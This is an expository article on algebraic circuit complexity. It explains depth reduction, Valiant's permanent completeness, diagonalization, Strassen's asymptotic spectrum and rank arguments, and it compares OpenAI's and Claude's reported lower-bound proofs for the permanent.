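The new circuit is larger than the original. It computes a separate factor [u : t] for every pair of intermediate results, which gives about s² polynomials. Each is a sum of up to s products, so the circuit needs on the order of s³ operations. The preliminary split by degree replaces s with roughly s · d², which brings the total to order s³d⁶.

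For a polynomial of degree n with a circuit of size n⁴, the new circuit has size of order n¹⁸. At n = 1,024, the original circuit has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) operations, which in the worst case form one long chain. The new circuit has a depth of several hundred, up to a constant factor, but its size is about 2¹⁸⁰. Repeating the procedure would increase the size further without improving the order of the depth, which is already (log n)².

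### Shortening the description

A circuit is a compressed description of a polynomial. Over a finite field, one can write the circuit as a string of bits that lists the operation and two inputs of every step. Over the complex numbers this fails, because a single constant can have infinitely many digits and hold an unlimited amount of information. The preprint's theorem covers both kinds of field, so a proof that only counted bits would not be enough.

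The standard remedy is to treat the constants as additional variables. Consider a template with N input variables and s multiplications, in which each multiplication has the form

gᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · hⱼ) · (Σⱼ bᵢⱼ · hⱼ)

Here the hⱼ are the number 1, the input variables and all earlier products, and the output is one more linear combination. Additions need no separate steps because they are part of the sums. Every circuit with at most s multiplications comes from some choice of values for the coefficients aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ and those of the output. The products have 2sN + s(s + 1) coefficients in total, and the output has another N + s + 1.

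A 10 × 10 matrix has N = 100 entries. If a circuit takes these entries as inputs and uses s = 10,000 multiplications, about 102 million coefficients are enough to describe the polynomial it computes. A general polynomial of degree 10 in 100 variables has about 47 trillion coefficients. The template is therefore much smaller than the full list of coefficients, but it only covers polynomials that have small circuits.

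Repeated squaring can raise the coefficients in the current template to powers as high as 2ˢ. This is a problem because the coefficients now count as variables, and a family in VP must have polynomial degree in all its variables. Depth reduction solves this problem. A template built from the flattened circuit has only about log₂ d rounds of multiplication, and each round multiplies a bounded number of earlier results, so the degree in the coefficients stays polynomial in d. This template is a family in VP, and one can use it, for instance, inside a sum that defines a family in VNP.

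### What small circuits for the permanent would shorten

These constructions don't depend on any assumption about the permanent, so on their own they cannot contradict one. A proof by contradiction can also assume that the t × t permanent has circuits of size t^c for some constant c, which would shorten a wide range of other computations.

Let f(x) = Σ g(x, e), summed over all m-bit strings e, where g has a formula of size less than s. Computing f term by term takes about s · 2ᵐ operations. But Valiant's rosettes and gadgets turn the sum into a permanent of size at most 6s, so if permanents of size n have circuits of size n^c, as the proof assumes, f has a circuit of size (6s)^c.

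With s = 1,000, m = 100 and c = 3, the direct method takes about 10³³ operations and the assumed circuit about 2 × 10¹¹. The number of operations in the assumed circuit depends on the size of the formula for g, not on the number of terms in the sum. If g has a small circuit but no small formula, one can first write g as a sum over additional bits, with a formula for each term. This increases the size only polynomially, and the two sums combine into one.

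Unlike the circuit for x¹⁶, the short circuit for f exists only if the permanent is easy, which the theorem rules out. A proof by contradiction can still use such circuits, and their implausible power should eventually produce the contradiction.

*A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, another paper from November 2026, shows how much one assumption of this kind can cover. It concerns identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a circuit computes the zero polynomial. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that randomness makes this easy for VP circuits. The test gives each variable a random value from a set of q numbers. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, a nonzero polynomial of degree d then evaluates to 0 with probability at most d/q. Derandomization means doing the same without random choices.

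The connection with the permanent comes from expanding a matrix along its first row. For a 3 × 3 matrix,

per(A) = a(1, 1) · per(A₁) + a(1, 2) · per(A₂) + a(1, 3) · per(A₃)

where Aⱼ is the 2 × 2 matrix left after deleting the first row and column j. Complexity theorists call a polynomial with such a rule downward self-reducible. Someone who guesses circuits for permanents of sizes 1 to n can check them by testing whether each one satisfies the rule, given the circuit for the size below. Each check is an identity test.

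For n × n matrices these tests have degree n, so a method that handles only low degrees cannot handle them. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* therefore replaces the permanent with "partition polynomials", which encode satisfiability problems. Solving such a problem means deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of conditions. One can choose the degree of these polynomials freely, and they are still downward self-reducible because one can fix the true-or-false variables one at a time.

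The permanent is one fixed polynomial for each n, evaluated at the input matrix, but partition polynomials differ from input to input. The argument therefore needs small circuits for many polynomials, with one size bound for all of them. The paper constructs a single family in VNP that has every partition polynomial as a projection. If VP and VNP were equal over a given finite field, this family would have small circuits, and so would all its projections.

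As with any complete family, the size bound stays polynomial, so there is no need to find a separate shortcut for each of the 2ⁿ inputs of length n. OpenAI's preprint gives a different proof and may use its assumption differently, but the example shows why it can help to replace the permanent with a more convenient polynomial before compressing anything.

### How the cost grows with repeated rounds

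A proof may need to shorten more than one computation in a row, for example by replacing a long sum with a small circuit, using that circuit inside a larger computation, and shortening the result again. Sums nested directly inside each other don't require this, since a sum over e of sums over e′ is a single sum over both strings. For yes-or-no problems, a more powerful shortcut is Seinosuke Toda's theorem, which Fortnow recalls. It reduces the entire polynomial-time hierarchy to the permanent. The problems in this hierarchy have any fixed number of alternating "for all" and "there exists" conditions, and each condition might have seemed to need a separate round of shortening.

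Where rounds are unavoidable, their costs compound. Suppose each round turns a computation of size S into one of size S^c. Starting from n, the sizes are n^c, then n^(c²), and after k rounds

n^(c^k)

For a fixed k, the size is still polynomial in n. Three rounds with c = 2, for example, give n⁸. If k grows with n, however slowly, the exponent grows without limit and the size is no longer polynomial. At n = 65,536 and c = 2, twelve rounds give size 2^65,536, which is about what Ryser's formula gives for the permanent without any compression.

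The size grows much less when each round multiplies it by a fixed power of n than when each round raises it to a power. Starting from size n, twelve rounds that each multiply the size by n² produce n²⁵, whereas twelve rounds of squaring produce n⁴⁰⁹⁶.

How much each round must reduce the number of bits depends on how much it increases the size of the computation. Suppose a sum runs over m = 65,536 bits, the computation starts at size n = 65,536, and a hypothetical step squares that size each time it reduces the number of bits. If the step halves the number of bits, getting down to one bit takes 16 rounds, and the size becomes n^(2¹⁶), or 2^1,048,576. Trying all 2^65,536 strings would take far less computation. If the step instead reduces m to its square root, the number of bits falls from 65,536 to 256, 16, 4 and then 2. Four rounds are enough, and the final size is n¹⁶ = 2²⁵⁶.

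So a halving step with this overhead is useless. In general, repeated halving takes about log₂ m rounds, while repeatedly taking square roots takes about log₂ log₂ m. With c = 2, the exponent 2^k ends up at m for halving and at log₂ m for square roots.

A proof of the preprint's actual bound has even less room. To show only that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits, one may assume that it has circuits of size t^c with a constant c. To reach exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))), one has to refute a weaker assumption, which allows size t^((log t)^(1/4)), up to the constant in the exponent. The larger the computation that goes into a round, the larger the exponent is in that round. For n = 2²⁵⁶ and base-2 logarithms the two assumptions permit the same size at first, but they soon diverge:

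| Rounds | Size if c stays at 4 | Size if the exponent is (log₂ t)^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^1,024 | 2^1,024 |
| 2 | 2^4,096 | about 2^5,793 |
| 3 | 2^16,384 | about 2^50,500 |
| 4 | 2^65,536 | about 2^758,000 |

Under the second assumption, k rounds produce a size of about exp((log n)^((5/4)^k)), again ignoring constants. The exponent on log n is 1.25 after one round, 1.56 after two and 2.44 after four. For fixed k, these sizes are still far below 2ⁿ, so the proof can use a few rounds if the final contradiction still works at these sizes.

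Neither Aaronson's description nor the exponent 5/4 shows whether the preprint applies its compression once or several times, because one step with a large loss could lead to the same bound as several steps with smaller losses. The argument as a whole stops working at size exp(C · (log n)^(5/4)) for a large enough constant C, where the theorem no longer rules out circuits for the permanent.

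## How diagonalization turns compression into a lower bound

To reach a contradiction, the proof needs both a compressed computation and a polynomial that computations of that kind cannot produce. The preprint's last step supplies this polynomial, and Aaronson identifies that step as a diagonalization.

Georg Cantor used the method in 1891 to prove that no list contains every infinite sequence of zeros and ones. Suppose a list begins like this:

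| | Digit 1 | Digit 2 | Digit 3 | Digit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence 1 | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sequence 2 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| Sequence 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 |
| Sequence 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The digits on the diagonal are 0, 1, 1, 0. Swapping zeros and ones gives a new sequence that begins 1, 0, 0, 1. Because it differs from sequence 1 in digit 1, from sequence 2 in digit 2, and so on, it isn't on the list.

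For a circuit lower bound, the list contains all polynomials with small circuits. The aim is to find a polynomial that differs from each of them in at least one coefficient.

### Ruling out many circuits with one coefficient

Over a finite field, we can write such a list. With 20 variables over the field with three elements, there are at most 2^1,611,030 circuits of 50,000 operations, while a polynomial with no exponent above 1 has only 1,048,576 coefficients. Cantor's method uses one coefficient for each circuit, so it would run out of coefficients after a tiny fraction of the list.

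We can instead rule out many circuits at once. The first coefficient of every polynomial on the list is 0, 1 or 2, and at least one of these values occurs in no more than a third of the entries. If we use that value as the new polynomial's first coefficient, the new polynomial differs from at least two thirds of the list, and we can cross those entries out. We then choose the second coefficient in the same way, counting only the entries that are left.

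Each round leaves at most a third of the remaining entries. There are at most 2^1,611,030 entries at the start, which is less than 3^1,016,447, so none are left after 1,016,447 rounds. The other coefficients can be 0, and the finished polynomial has no circuit with 50,000 operations.

### Circuits with free constants

Over an infinite field, there are infinitely many circuits of each size because their constants can vary, so crossing out two thirds of the list at a time no longer works. A polynomial still has only finitely many coefficients, and the proof uses geometry instead of counting.

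A circuit that computes t · (u + t · v), where u and v are variables and t is a constant that one may choose freely, outputs tu + t²v. The coefficients of u and v are (t, t²), and as t varies, these points form the parabola y = x². The polynomial v has coefficients (0, 1), which is not on the parabola, so no choice of t gives v. The expression y − x² distinguishes v from every polynomial these circuits can compute, because it is 0 at every point (t, t²) and 1 at (0, 1).

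Larger circuits work the same way. If a template has p free constants and its output has M coefficients, each a polynomial of degree at most D in those constants, then the template defines a map from p-dimensional space to M-dimensional space. When M is larger than p, some nonzero polynomial A in M variables vanishes on the whole image of this map, as y − x² does on the parabola.

We can find A by writing it with unknown coefficients and degree at most e, then substituting the M coefficients of the template's output. This gives a polynomial of degree at most eD in the free constants. Requiring it to be identically zero gives a system of linear equations in the unknowns. As e increases, the number of unknowns grows like e^M and the number of equations only like e^p, so eventually there are more unknowns than equations and the system has a nonzero solution.

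For the parabola, e = 2 is enough. A then has six unknown coefficients, those of 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Substituting t for x and t² for y gives a polynomial of degree 4 in t, whose five coefficients must all be 0. This means that the coefficients of 1, x, xy and y² in A are 0, and that the coefficients of y and x² add up to 0. The solutions are therefore the constant multiples of y − x².

A nonzero polynomial cannot vanish at every point over an infinite field, so the image misses some points. If there are twice as many coefficients as free constants, some nonzero polynomial A of degree at most 12pD vanishes on the whole image. In characteristic zero, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that A is nonzero at some point whose coordinates are whole numbers between 0 and 12pD. This point lies outside the image, so some polynomial with small whole-number coefficients has no circuit of the given form,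 even though the circuits may use constants with infinitely many digits.

This last step can fail over a finite field. The polynomial x³ − x is nonzero, but it is 0 at every element of the field with three elements. The crossing-out method still works over finite fields.

### Missed points that are limits

A point outside the image can still be a limit of points in it. Suppose a template has two free constants a and b and computes a · (u + b · v). Its coefficients on u and v are (a, ab). These never equal (0, 1), the coefficients of v, because a = 0 makes both 0. But setting a = ε and b = 1/ε gives (ε, 1), which approaches (0, 1) as ε goes to 0. So v has a border circuit of this form but no exact one.

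No nonzero polynomial A can detect this miss, because A would have to vanish at every point (a, ab). These points include every point of the plane whose x-coordinate is not 0, and over an infinite field only the zero polynomial vanishes at all of those. When a polynomial A does vanish on the image of a map, it also vanishes at every limit of points in the image. So if A is nonzero at the coefficients of some polynomial, that polynomial has neither a circuit nor a border circuit of the given form.

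The same gap appears in more powerful models. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) studies algebraic branching programs of fixed width, which compute polynomials by multiplying matrices of a fixed size. It treats each polynomial as its vector of coefficients and enlarges the set of computable polynomials to include every vector that satisfies all the polynomial equations that hold on the whole set. It then gives an explicit polynomial with whole-number coefficients that is in the enlarged set but that no branching program of the given width and degree computes.

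To get the preprint's border bound, the diagonal polynomial has to avoid such limits too.

### Getting the hard polynomial into VNP

These arguments prove that hard polynomials exist. But Valiant's conjecture requires a hard polynomial in VNP, so it must also be possible to write the polynomial as a sum of terms that small arithmetic circuits can compute.

A standard way to do this starts from the coefficients. Let c(e) be the coefficient of the product of those variables xⱼ for which eⱼ = 1. Then

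f(x) = Σ c(e) · ∏ⱼ (eⱼ · xⱼ + 1 − eⱼ)

where e runs over all strings of n zeros and ones. A factor is xⱼ when eⱼ = 1 and 1 when eⱼ = 0, so each string contributes exactly its own term. If a small circuit of low degree computes c(e) from the bits of e, then f is in VNP.

The permanent meets this condition. The coefficient for a choice of entries is 1 if the choice includes exactly one entry from each row and exactly one from each column, and 0 otherwise. A small circuit can check this for any choice.

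The coefficients of the polynomial that avoids all circuits of 50,000 operations are much harder to compute. The millionth coefficient depends on which circuits remain after the first 999,999 rounds. Finding it directly requires going through a list of up to 2^1,611,030 circuits repeatedly. A sum in VNP can run over exponentially many circuits, but here the result of each count determines which circuits to count next.

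One could instead define the hard polynomial as the first one, in some fixed order, that no small circuit computes. This avoids the rounds but still requires the search. Complexity theorists call the general problem range avoidance. Given a circuit with more output bits than input bits, the task is to find an output that it never produces. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* assumes that identity testing over the integers is in NP and uses range avoidance to construct hard polynomials. It concludes that either VP and VNP differ over the integers, or guessing and checking can produce polynomials of constant degree with the largest possible circuit size.

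### A different polynomial for every exponent

Proving a lower bound against circuits of size n^k for one fixed k is much easier than proving one against all polynomial sizes at once. For every k, even VP contains a family of polynomials that has no circuits of size n^k.

For each fixed k, the crossing-out method gives a family of polynomials that has polynomial-size circuits, but none of size n^k. Over a finite field, describing a circuit with n^k operations takes roughly 2k · n^k · log₂ n bits. For large n this is less than n^(k+1), so some polynomial with at most n^(k+1) terms is not computed by any of these circuits. Adding up its terms one by one takes about n^(k+2) operations, which is still polynomial. Finding its coefficients may take an extremely long time, but a family can be in VP without a method for finding its circuits.

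Such bounds become interesting when a single algorithm must define the hard family for all n. Researchers have studied them longest for Boolean circuits, which use logical operations on bits. In 1982 Ravi Kannan proved that for every k, the class Σ₂P contains a problem that Boolean circuits of size n^k cannot solve. Problems in Σ₂P have one "there exists" condition followed by one "for all" condition.

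The usual proof starts with the first truth table that no circuit of size n^k produces. Stating that a table is the first one takes more alternating conditions than Σ₂P allows, so the proof considers two cases. If some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, then that problem has no circuits of size n^k, and it is in Σ₂P because NP is part of Σ₂P. If every problem in NP has polynomial-size circuits, a theorem of Karp and Lipton reduces any fixed number of alternating conditions to two, so the truth table defines a problem in Σ₂P.

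Researchers later proved such bounds for other classes. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* lists several, including one that Vinodchandran and Aaronson proved for PP. A PP problem is to decide whether more than half of exponentially many candidates pass a quick test, which makes PP a Boolean relative of VNP. The same paper notes that no such bounds are known for NP.

Less had been proved about algebraic circuits. The paper still listed as open whether some explicit family of polynomials in t variables, over a fixed finite field and with degree polynomial in t, needs more than order t log t operations. The preprint's theorem answers this question for every finite field of odd characteristic, because the n × n permanent has t = n² variables and needs more operations than any fixed power of t.

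Lower bounds of n^k for each k don't by themselves give a superpolynomial lower bound for the permanent. Suppose the k-th family has no circuits of size n^k, and its n-th member is a projection of a permanent of size n^a. That permanent then needs more than n^k operations, which is its size to the power k/a. For the bound to be superpolynomial, k/a has to grow without limit. But a sum over descriptions of circuits with n^k operations needs at least about n^k bits, and the matching permanent is at least that large. So a is at least k, and the resulting bound is at most linear in the permanent's size, which is weaker than the trivial quadratic bound.

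### Using the permanent against itself

Kannan's argument also works if we assume that the permanent is easy, meaning that it has polynomial-size circuits over the integers. A prover can then write the circuits down, and a randomized verifier can check them by expanding each matrix along its first row. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* restates the known result that this puts all of Σ₂P into MA, the class of problems that a randomized verifier can decide with the help of a written proof. Kannan's hard problems would then be in MA too.

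So either the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits over the integers, or for every k, MA contains a problem without circuits of size n^k. Before November 2026, nobody knew which alternative holds. The November theorem proves the first, so the argument no longer gives any information about MA.

Santhanam and Tzameret (2024) connected diagonalization with Valiant's conjecture through the length of proofs. They constructed a sequence of logical formulas about proofs in IPS, a proof system in which a proof is an algebraic circuit. Each formula states that IPS has no short proofs of certain other formulas, which encode VP ≠ VNP at a different input length. They showed that the sequence has no polynomial-size IPS proofs exactly when VP and VNP differ. This equivalence left the conjecture open. Now that the conjecture is proved, the equivalence gives a superpolynomial lower bound on the length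 of these proofs, over the fields to which both results apply.

### What the diagonal polynomial has to achieve

Neither Aaronson nor the press reports describe the preprint's diagonal polynomial or explain why it is in VNP. But the overhead of Valiant's construction shows how much such a polynomial must achieve in a proof by contradiction.

In the earlier example, the t × t permanent has circuits of size t³, and f is a sum over bit strings whose terms have a formula of size less than 1,000. So f is a projection of a permanent of size at most 6,000 and has a circuit with at most 216 billion operations. To produce a contradiction, the diagonal polynomial must have no circuit of that size, yet still be a sum whose terms have a formula of size less than 1,000.

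Summing over all circuits of that size is impossible because describing a single circuit takes about 16 trillion bits, and the formula has room for fewer than 1,000 bits. Each operation in the circuit takes about 76 bits to describe, since the description has to identify two of roughly 216 billion earlier results.

No encoding can shorten the descriptions of all these circuits to 1,000 bits. A circuit with s operations can compute any polynomial in one variable with about s/2 coefficients, by repeatedly multiplying by the variable and adding the next coefficient. Over the field with three elements, this gives about 3^(s/2) different polynomials, so telling them apart takes about 170 billion bits when s = 216 billion.

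But f only has to differ from the polynomials that the assumption would allow it to be, not from every circuit of that size. All of these polynomials are projections of the 6,000 × 6,000 permanent, so each can be described by listing what goes into the matrix's 36 million entries. Each entry is one of 20 variables or three constants, so the list takes about 163 million bits. The description is now about 100,000 times shorter because all the projections share one circuit for the permanent.

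The list is still far too long for a formula of size 1,000. It has to be, because if f is itself a projection of the 6,000 × 6,000 permanent, f cannot differ from every such projection. A successful proof must use the assumed circuits for the permanent to shorten the list in a way that excludes f. The compression may do this, but Aaronson's description does not make that clear.

The same accounting applies to the full theorem. Let T be the size of the permanent that has the diagonal polynomial as a projection, and let s be the circuit size that the polynomial avoids. To refute circuits of size exp(c · (log t)^(5/4)) for the t × t permanent, the proof needs

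exp(c · (log T)^(5/4)) ≤ s

Apart from constants, log T can be at most (log s)^(4/5). For example, if no circuit of size 2^32,768 computes the polynomial, the permanent that expresses it can have size at most 2^4,096, the eighth root of 2^32,768. By contrast, T was at least as large as s in the argument for a fixed exponent k.

### The exponent 5/4

The public accounts of the preprint also leave out which quantities balance to produce the exponent 5/4. One can still translate the exponent into a condition on the size of the matrix. Suppose a proof rules out circuits of size n^r for the n × n permanent as soon as log₂ n is at least r^j, where j is a fixed number. For a given n, the largest exponent it rules out is r = (log₂ n)^(1/j). With logarithms to base 2 in the exponent, the bound is therefore

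n^r = 2^((log₂ n)^(1 + 1/j))

| Required log₂ n | Exponent of log n in the bound | n from which n¹⁰ operations are too few |
|---|---|---|
| r | 2 | 2^10 = 1,024 |
| r² | 3/2 | 2^100 |
| r³ | 4/3 | 2^1,000 |
| r⁴ | 5/4 | 2^10,000 |

The preprint's bound corresponds to r⁴. A condition of this type is to be expected in a proof by contradiction, because each use of the assumed circuits requires more resources when r is larger, and n must then be larger to compensate.

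The exponent 5/4 comes from the preprint's method rather than from the permanent itself, since the Claude paper proves a bound with exponent 4/3. Going from r⁴ to r³ would require a proof that loses less as r grows, and without the preprint's lemmas one cannot tell which of its steps causes the loss.

### From the diagonal polynomial to the permanent

Suppose the diagonalization produces a family in VNP whose m-th member needs circuits of size at least exp(c · (log m)^(5/4)). By Valiant's theorem, this polynomial is a projection of the n × n permanent with n = m^k, for some constant k, so the permanent needs circuits at least as large. Writing the bound in terms of n changes the constant from c to c/k^(5/4) but leaves the exponent 5/4 unchanged, as in the transfer from the permanent to other VNP-complete families.

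For actual values of n, the loss is considerable. If k = 3, m = 2^4,096 and c = 1 (with base-2 logarithms), the diagonal polynomial needs 2^32,768 operations, which is m⁸. The permanent has size n = 2^12,288, so the same number of operations is only about n^2.67. If c had stayed the same when the bound was restated in terms of n, the bound would have been about n^10.5.

The lower bound carries over to the permanent because the size of the permanent needed to express the diagonal polynomial is only polynomial in m. If the size were n = m^(log m) instead, then log n would be (log m)², and the bound exp((log m)^(5/4)) would equal exp((log n)^(5/8)). That is smaller than n, so the bound would be too weak to be useful.

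Lower bounds for border circuits carry over in the same way. Replacing the inputs of a border circuit with variables or constants gives a border circuit of the same size for the new polynomial. So if the diagonal polynomial has no small border circuits, neither does the permanent.

The argument must fail for the determinant, because the determinant has circuits of order n⁴. *The Algebraic Cost of a Boolean Sum* (2025) traces the difference to a property it calls the "cost of a boolean sum," which the permanent has and the determinant lacks. The difference also holds for border circuits. The rosettes and gadgets in Valiant's construction make it possible to write a sum over 0 and 1 as a somewhat larger permanent.

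## How the OpenAI proof compares with the Claude proof

Anthropic's paper proves a stronger bound than the preprint for exact circuits. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, gives the bound as 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations for the n × n permanent. The exponent on the logarithm is 4/3, compared with 5/4 in the preprint, so Anthropic's bound is larger for all sufficiently large n, whatever the hidden constants.

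According to Fortnow, the Claude proof uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to split into two cases, then settles one with a rank argument and the other with a diagonalization. No public account describes the OpenAI preprint's argument in comparable detail, so the arguments are harder to compare than the results.

### The two results side by side

The bounds in this table come from Aaronson, and most of the other figures come from 凤凰网. The number of Lean files comes from *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026). The rows for particular values of n use base-2 logarithms and set the hidden constants to 1.

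| | OpenAI preprint | Claude paper |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for the permanent | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) |
| At n = 2^16 | n² | about n^2.5 |
| At n = 2^256 | n⁴ | about n^6.3 |
| At n = 2^4,096 | n⁸ | n¹⁶ |
| Fields for this bound | characteristic not 2 | characteristic not 2 |
| VP ≠ VNP in characteristic 2 | not reported | yes, according to the title |
| Border circuits | yes, but not in Lean | not reported |
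| Pages | about 30 | 70 |
| Lean code | about 440,000 lines | about 73,000 lines in 324 files |

With these constants, the Claude bound passes the trivial bound of n² at n = 256, and the preprint's bound does so only at n = 65,536. But the exponents 4/3 and 5/4 differ by only 1/12, so the real constants could easily reverse this order at any n of interest. If the preprint's constant were twice as large as the Claude paper's, the preprint would give the better bound up to n = 2^4,096, where (log₂ n)^(1/12) reaches 2. If it were ten times as large, the Claude bound would be better only once log₂ n exceeded a trillion.

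For large n, the Claude bound implies the preprint's bound for exact circuits but not its bound for border circuits. Each paper therefore proves something the other does not, unless the Claude paper also covers border circuits, which no report mentions.

Faisal gives the Claude paper's title as "VP ≠ VNP over every field", while Aaronson writes that the lower bounds in both papers leave out characteristic 2. Both can be right, because Aaronson is describing the bound for the permanent, which is easy to compute in characteristic 2, and the title refers to the two classes. 凤凰网 mentions that a different polynomial is needed there but doesn't identify the one the Claude paper uses. Whichever it is, the result also applies to the Hamilton cycle polynomial, which is VNP-complete in characteristic 2 as well.

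Extending a proof to characteristic 2 may take little extra work. If a diagonalization also produces a hard polynomial in VNP over fields of characteristic 2, then VP and VNP differ over those fields, and the proof doesn't need Valiant's gadget, which uses the fraction ½. It is not publicly known whether the preprint's diagonalization works in characteristic 2.

The preprint has nearly 15,000 lines of Lean code per page, compared with about 1,000 for the Claude paper. This doesn't indicate which proof is simpler, because the length of formal code is a poor measure of difficulty.

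### The asymptotic spectrum

As Vrana and Zuiddam recount in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected* (2026), Strassen developed this theory between 1986 and 1991 to study matrix multiplication. The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers, but in 1969 Strassen found a way that takes seven. Since the entries can themselves be matrices, his method multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64, and 8 × 8 matrices with 343 instead of 512. The number of multiplications needed for large matrices therefore depends on how few are needed to solve many copies of a small problem together.

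The small problems are tensors. For this purpose a tensor is a polynomial whose terms each contain one variable from each of three groups, x, y and z. An example is

W = x₁y₁z₂ + x₁y₂z₁ + x₂y₁z₁

The simplest tensors are the unit tensors, which consist of r separate products:

⟨r⟩ = x₁y₁z₁ + x₂y₂z₂ + … + x_r y_r z_r

One tensor can be turned into another if replacing each of its variables with a linear combination of new variables from the same group gives the other tensor. The rank of a tensor is the smallest r for which ⟨r⟩ can be turned into it, which is the number of products needed to compute it. The n-th power of a tensor is the product of n copies with separate variables. Each combination of n x-variables, one from each copy, counts as a single new x-variable, and likewise for y and z.

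A single copy of W costs three products, so ten copies cost at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049. There is a cheaper way, which uses the trick that approximated x²y with two cubes:

((x₁ + εx₂)(y₁ + εy₂)(z₁ + εz₂) − x₁y₁z₁)/ε = W + terms containing ε

The left side has only two products. Its n-th power has 2ⁿ products and is a polynomial of degree 2n in ε, so its values at 2n + 1 choices of ε determine the value it would have at ε = 0, which is the n-th power of W. Combining these values takes (2n + 1) · 2ⁿ products, or 21,504 for ten copies. As n grows, the factor 2n + 1 matters less and less, and the number of products comes closer to doubling with each added copy.

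So in the long run ⟨2⟩ is enough to make W, but not the other way round. Strassen showed that n copies of W yield only about 1.89ⁿ separate products, where 1.89 is 3/2^(2/3) rounded. Ten copies of W yield at most 581 products, while ten copies of ⟨2⟩ contain 1,024.

To prove that no clever substitution does better, one needs a measure that substitutions cannot increase. Vrana and Zuiddam define the asymptotic spectrum as the set of all functions f that assign a number f(t) ≥ 0 to every tensor t and obey four rules:

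- f(⟨1⟩) = 1.
- If two tensors share no variables, f of their sum is the sum of their values.
- f of a product of tensors is the product of their values.
- If t can be turned into s, then f(s) is at most f(t).

The first two rules give ⟨2⟩ the value 2 under every such measure. One of the measures gives W a value of about 1.89. By the third rule, the value of ten copies of W is the tenth power of the unrounded number, which is about 581.2. By the fourth rule, ten copies therefore cannot produce 582 separate products.

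Strassen's duality theorem shows that only measures can rule out a conversion. If f(s) ≤ f(t) for every measure f in the spectrum, then n copies of s can be made from n copies of t plus a number of extra copies that becomes negligible relative to n. The theorem guarantees this without anyone having to find the conversion or list the measures, and for tensors nobody knows the full list. Vrana and Zuiddam point out that if there were no measures beyond the known ones, n × n matrices could be multiplied in roughly n² operations. The best known exponent is 9/4, from one of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

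For matrices, which have two groups of variables instead of three, the spectrum contains only one measure, the rank, and it alone determines which conversions are possible. With three groups there are many measures, and they can give different results. Three of them are the "flattening ranks", each obtained by merging two of the groups and taking the rank of the resulting matrix. All three equal 2 for both W and ⟨2⟩, so they don't show that W is weaker.

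Fortnow writes of a variant of the spectrum, so the Claude proof may apply the idea to something other than tensors. The theory has such variants because it only needs objects that can be added, multiplied and compared. One variant concerns error-free communication. Suppose an alphabet has five letters arranged in a circle, and a receiver may confuse each letter with its neighbours. At most two letters are safe to use together, which gives 2 · 2 = 4 safe two-letter words. A better choice of words gives five: 00, 12, 24, 31 and 43, with the letters numbered 0 to 4 around the circle. A measure that László Lovász introduced in 1979 has the value √5, about 2.24, for this alphabet, which proves that words of n letters never allow more than (√5)ⁿ messages. For ten letters the limit is 3,125, which is exactly how many words can be made by joining five of the two-letter words, with repeats allowed.

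### From a spectrum to two cases

A duality theorem is a natural way to split a proof into two cases. For any two objects s and t, either large powers of t can be converted into large powers of s, or some measure rules this out. A conversion gives a more efficient way to produce many copies of s. A measure that rules it out is large for s and small for t, and such measures often give lower bounds.

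This suggests that the conversion in the Claude proof could provide the "compression" or "shortening" that Aaronson noticed before the diagonalization, and that the measure could lead to the rank argument. But this is only a guess, because Fortnow doesn't say which objects the proof compares or which case leads to which argument.

The split would also explain why the proof can use a rank argument. A small example shows that a rank argument alone works poorly for the permanent.

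### What a rank argument can and cannot do

Suppose we split the variables of a polynomial into two groups. We can then make a table with a row for every product of variables from one group and a column for every product from the other. Each entry is the coefficient of the term we get by multiplying the row's product by the column's. For (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂), the rows for x₁ and x₂ are both (1, 1), so the table has rank 1. For x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, those rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the rank is 2.

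If a polynomial is the product of a polynomial in the x variables and one in the y variables, its table has rank at most 1. Adding polynomials adds their tables, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so a polynomial whose table has rank r needs at least r such products, however they are chosen. For example, the table of x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ has rank 2, so the polynomial is not a single product.

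The entries of a 4 × 4 matrix can be split into two groups, the top two rows and the bottom two. Each term of the permanent uses two of the four columns in the top rows and the remaining two in the bottom rows. There are six ways to choose two columns, so the permanent is a sum of six products, each a 2 × 2 permanent from the top times one from the bottom. The six top permanents have no terms in common, and neither do the six bottom ones, so the table has rank 6 and no shorter sum of this kind exists. For a 20 × 20 matrix cut in half the same way, the rank is 184,756.

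These ranks grow exponentially, but the determinant has the same ones, because expanding it along the top half of the rows changes only some signs. The determinant has small circuits, so a large rank in this table isn't evidence that a polynomial lacks them. The bound on the number of products holds for both polynomials, but a circuit doesn't have to compute them in this form.

*A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, a paper on Anthropic's website, uses rank in a different way. It shows that formulas for the permanent over fields of characteristic zero have size at least of order n⁴/log n. The proof takes a block of about log n matrix entries, no two in the same row or column, and expands the permanent in those entries, with coefficients that are polynomials in the remaining entries. By a known theorem, if many of these coefficients are independent, the entries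 in the block must occur many times in the formula.

Polynomials are independent here if no polynomial equation connects them. For example, x + y and xy are independent, but x + y and x² + 2xy + y² are not, since the second is the square of the first. In characteristic zero, independence can again be tested by computing a rank, this time of the table of partial derivatives. For x + y and xy, the rows of that table are (1, 1) and (y, x), so the rank is 2 as long as x and y differ. For x + y and its square, one row is always a multiple of the other, so the rank is only 1.

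Each block of log n entries has on the order of n² independent coefficients, so the formula must use that block's entries about n² times. The matrix holds about n²/log n such blocks, which gives a total of about n⁴/log n. This method cannot give a bound above n⁴, because there are at most n² blocks and, with only n² variables, no block can have more than n² independent coefficients.

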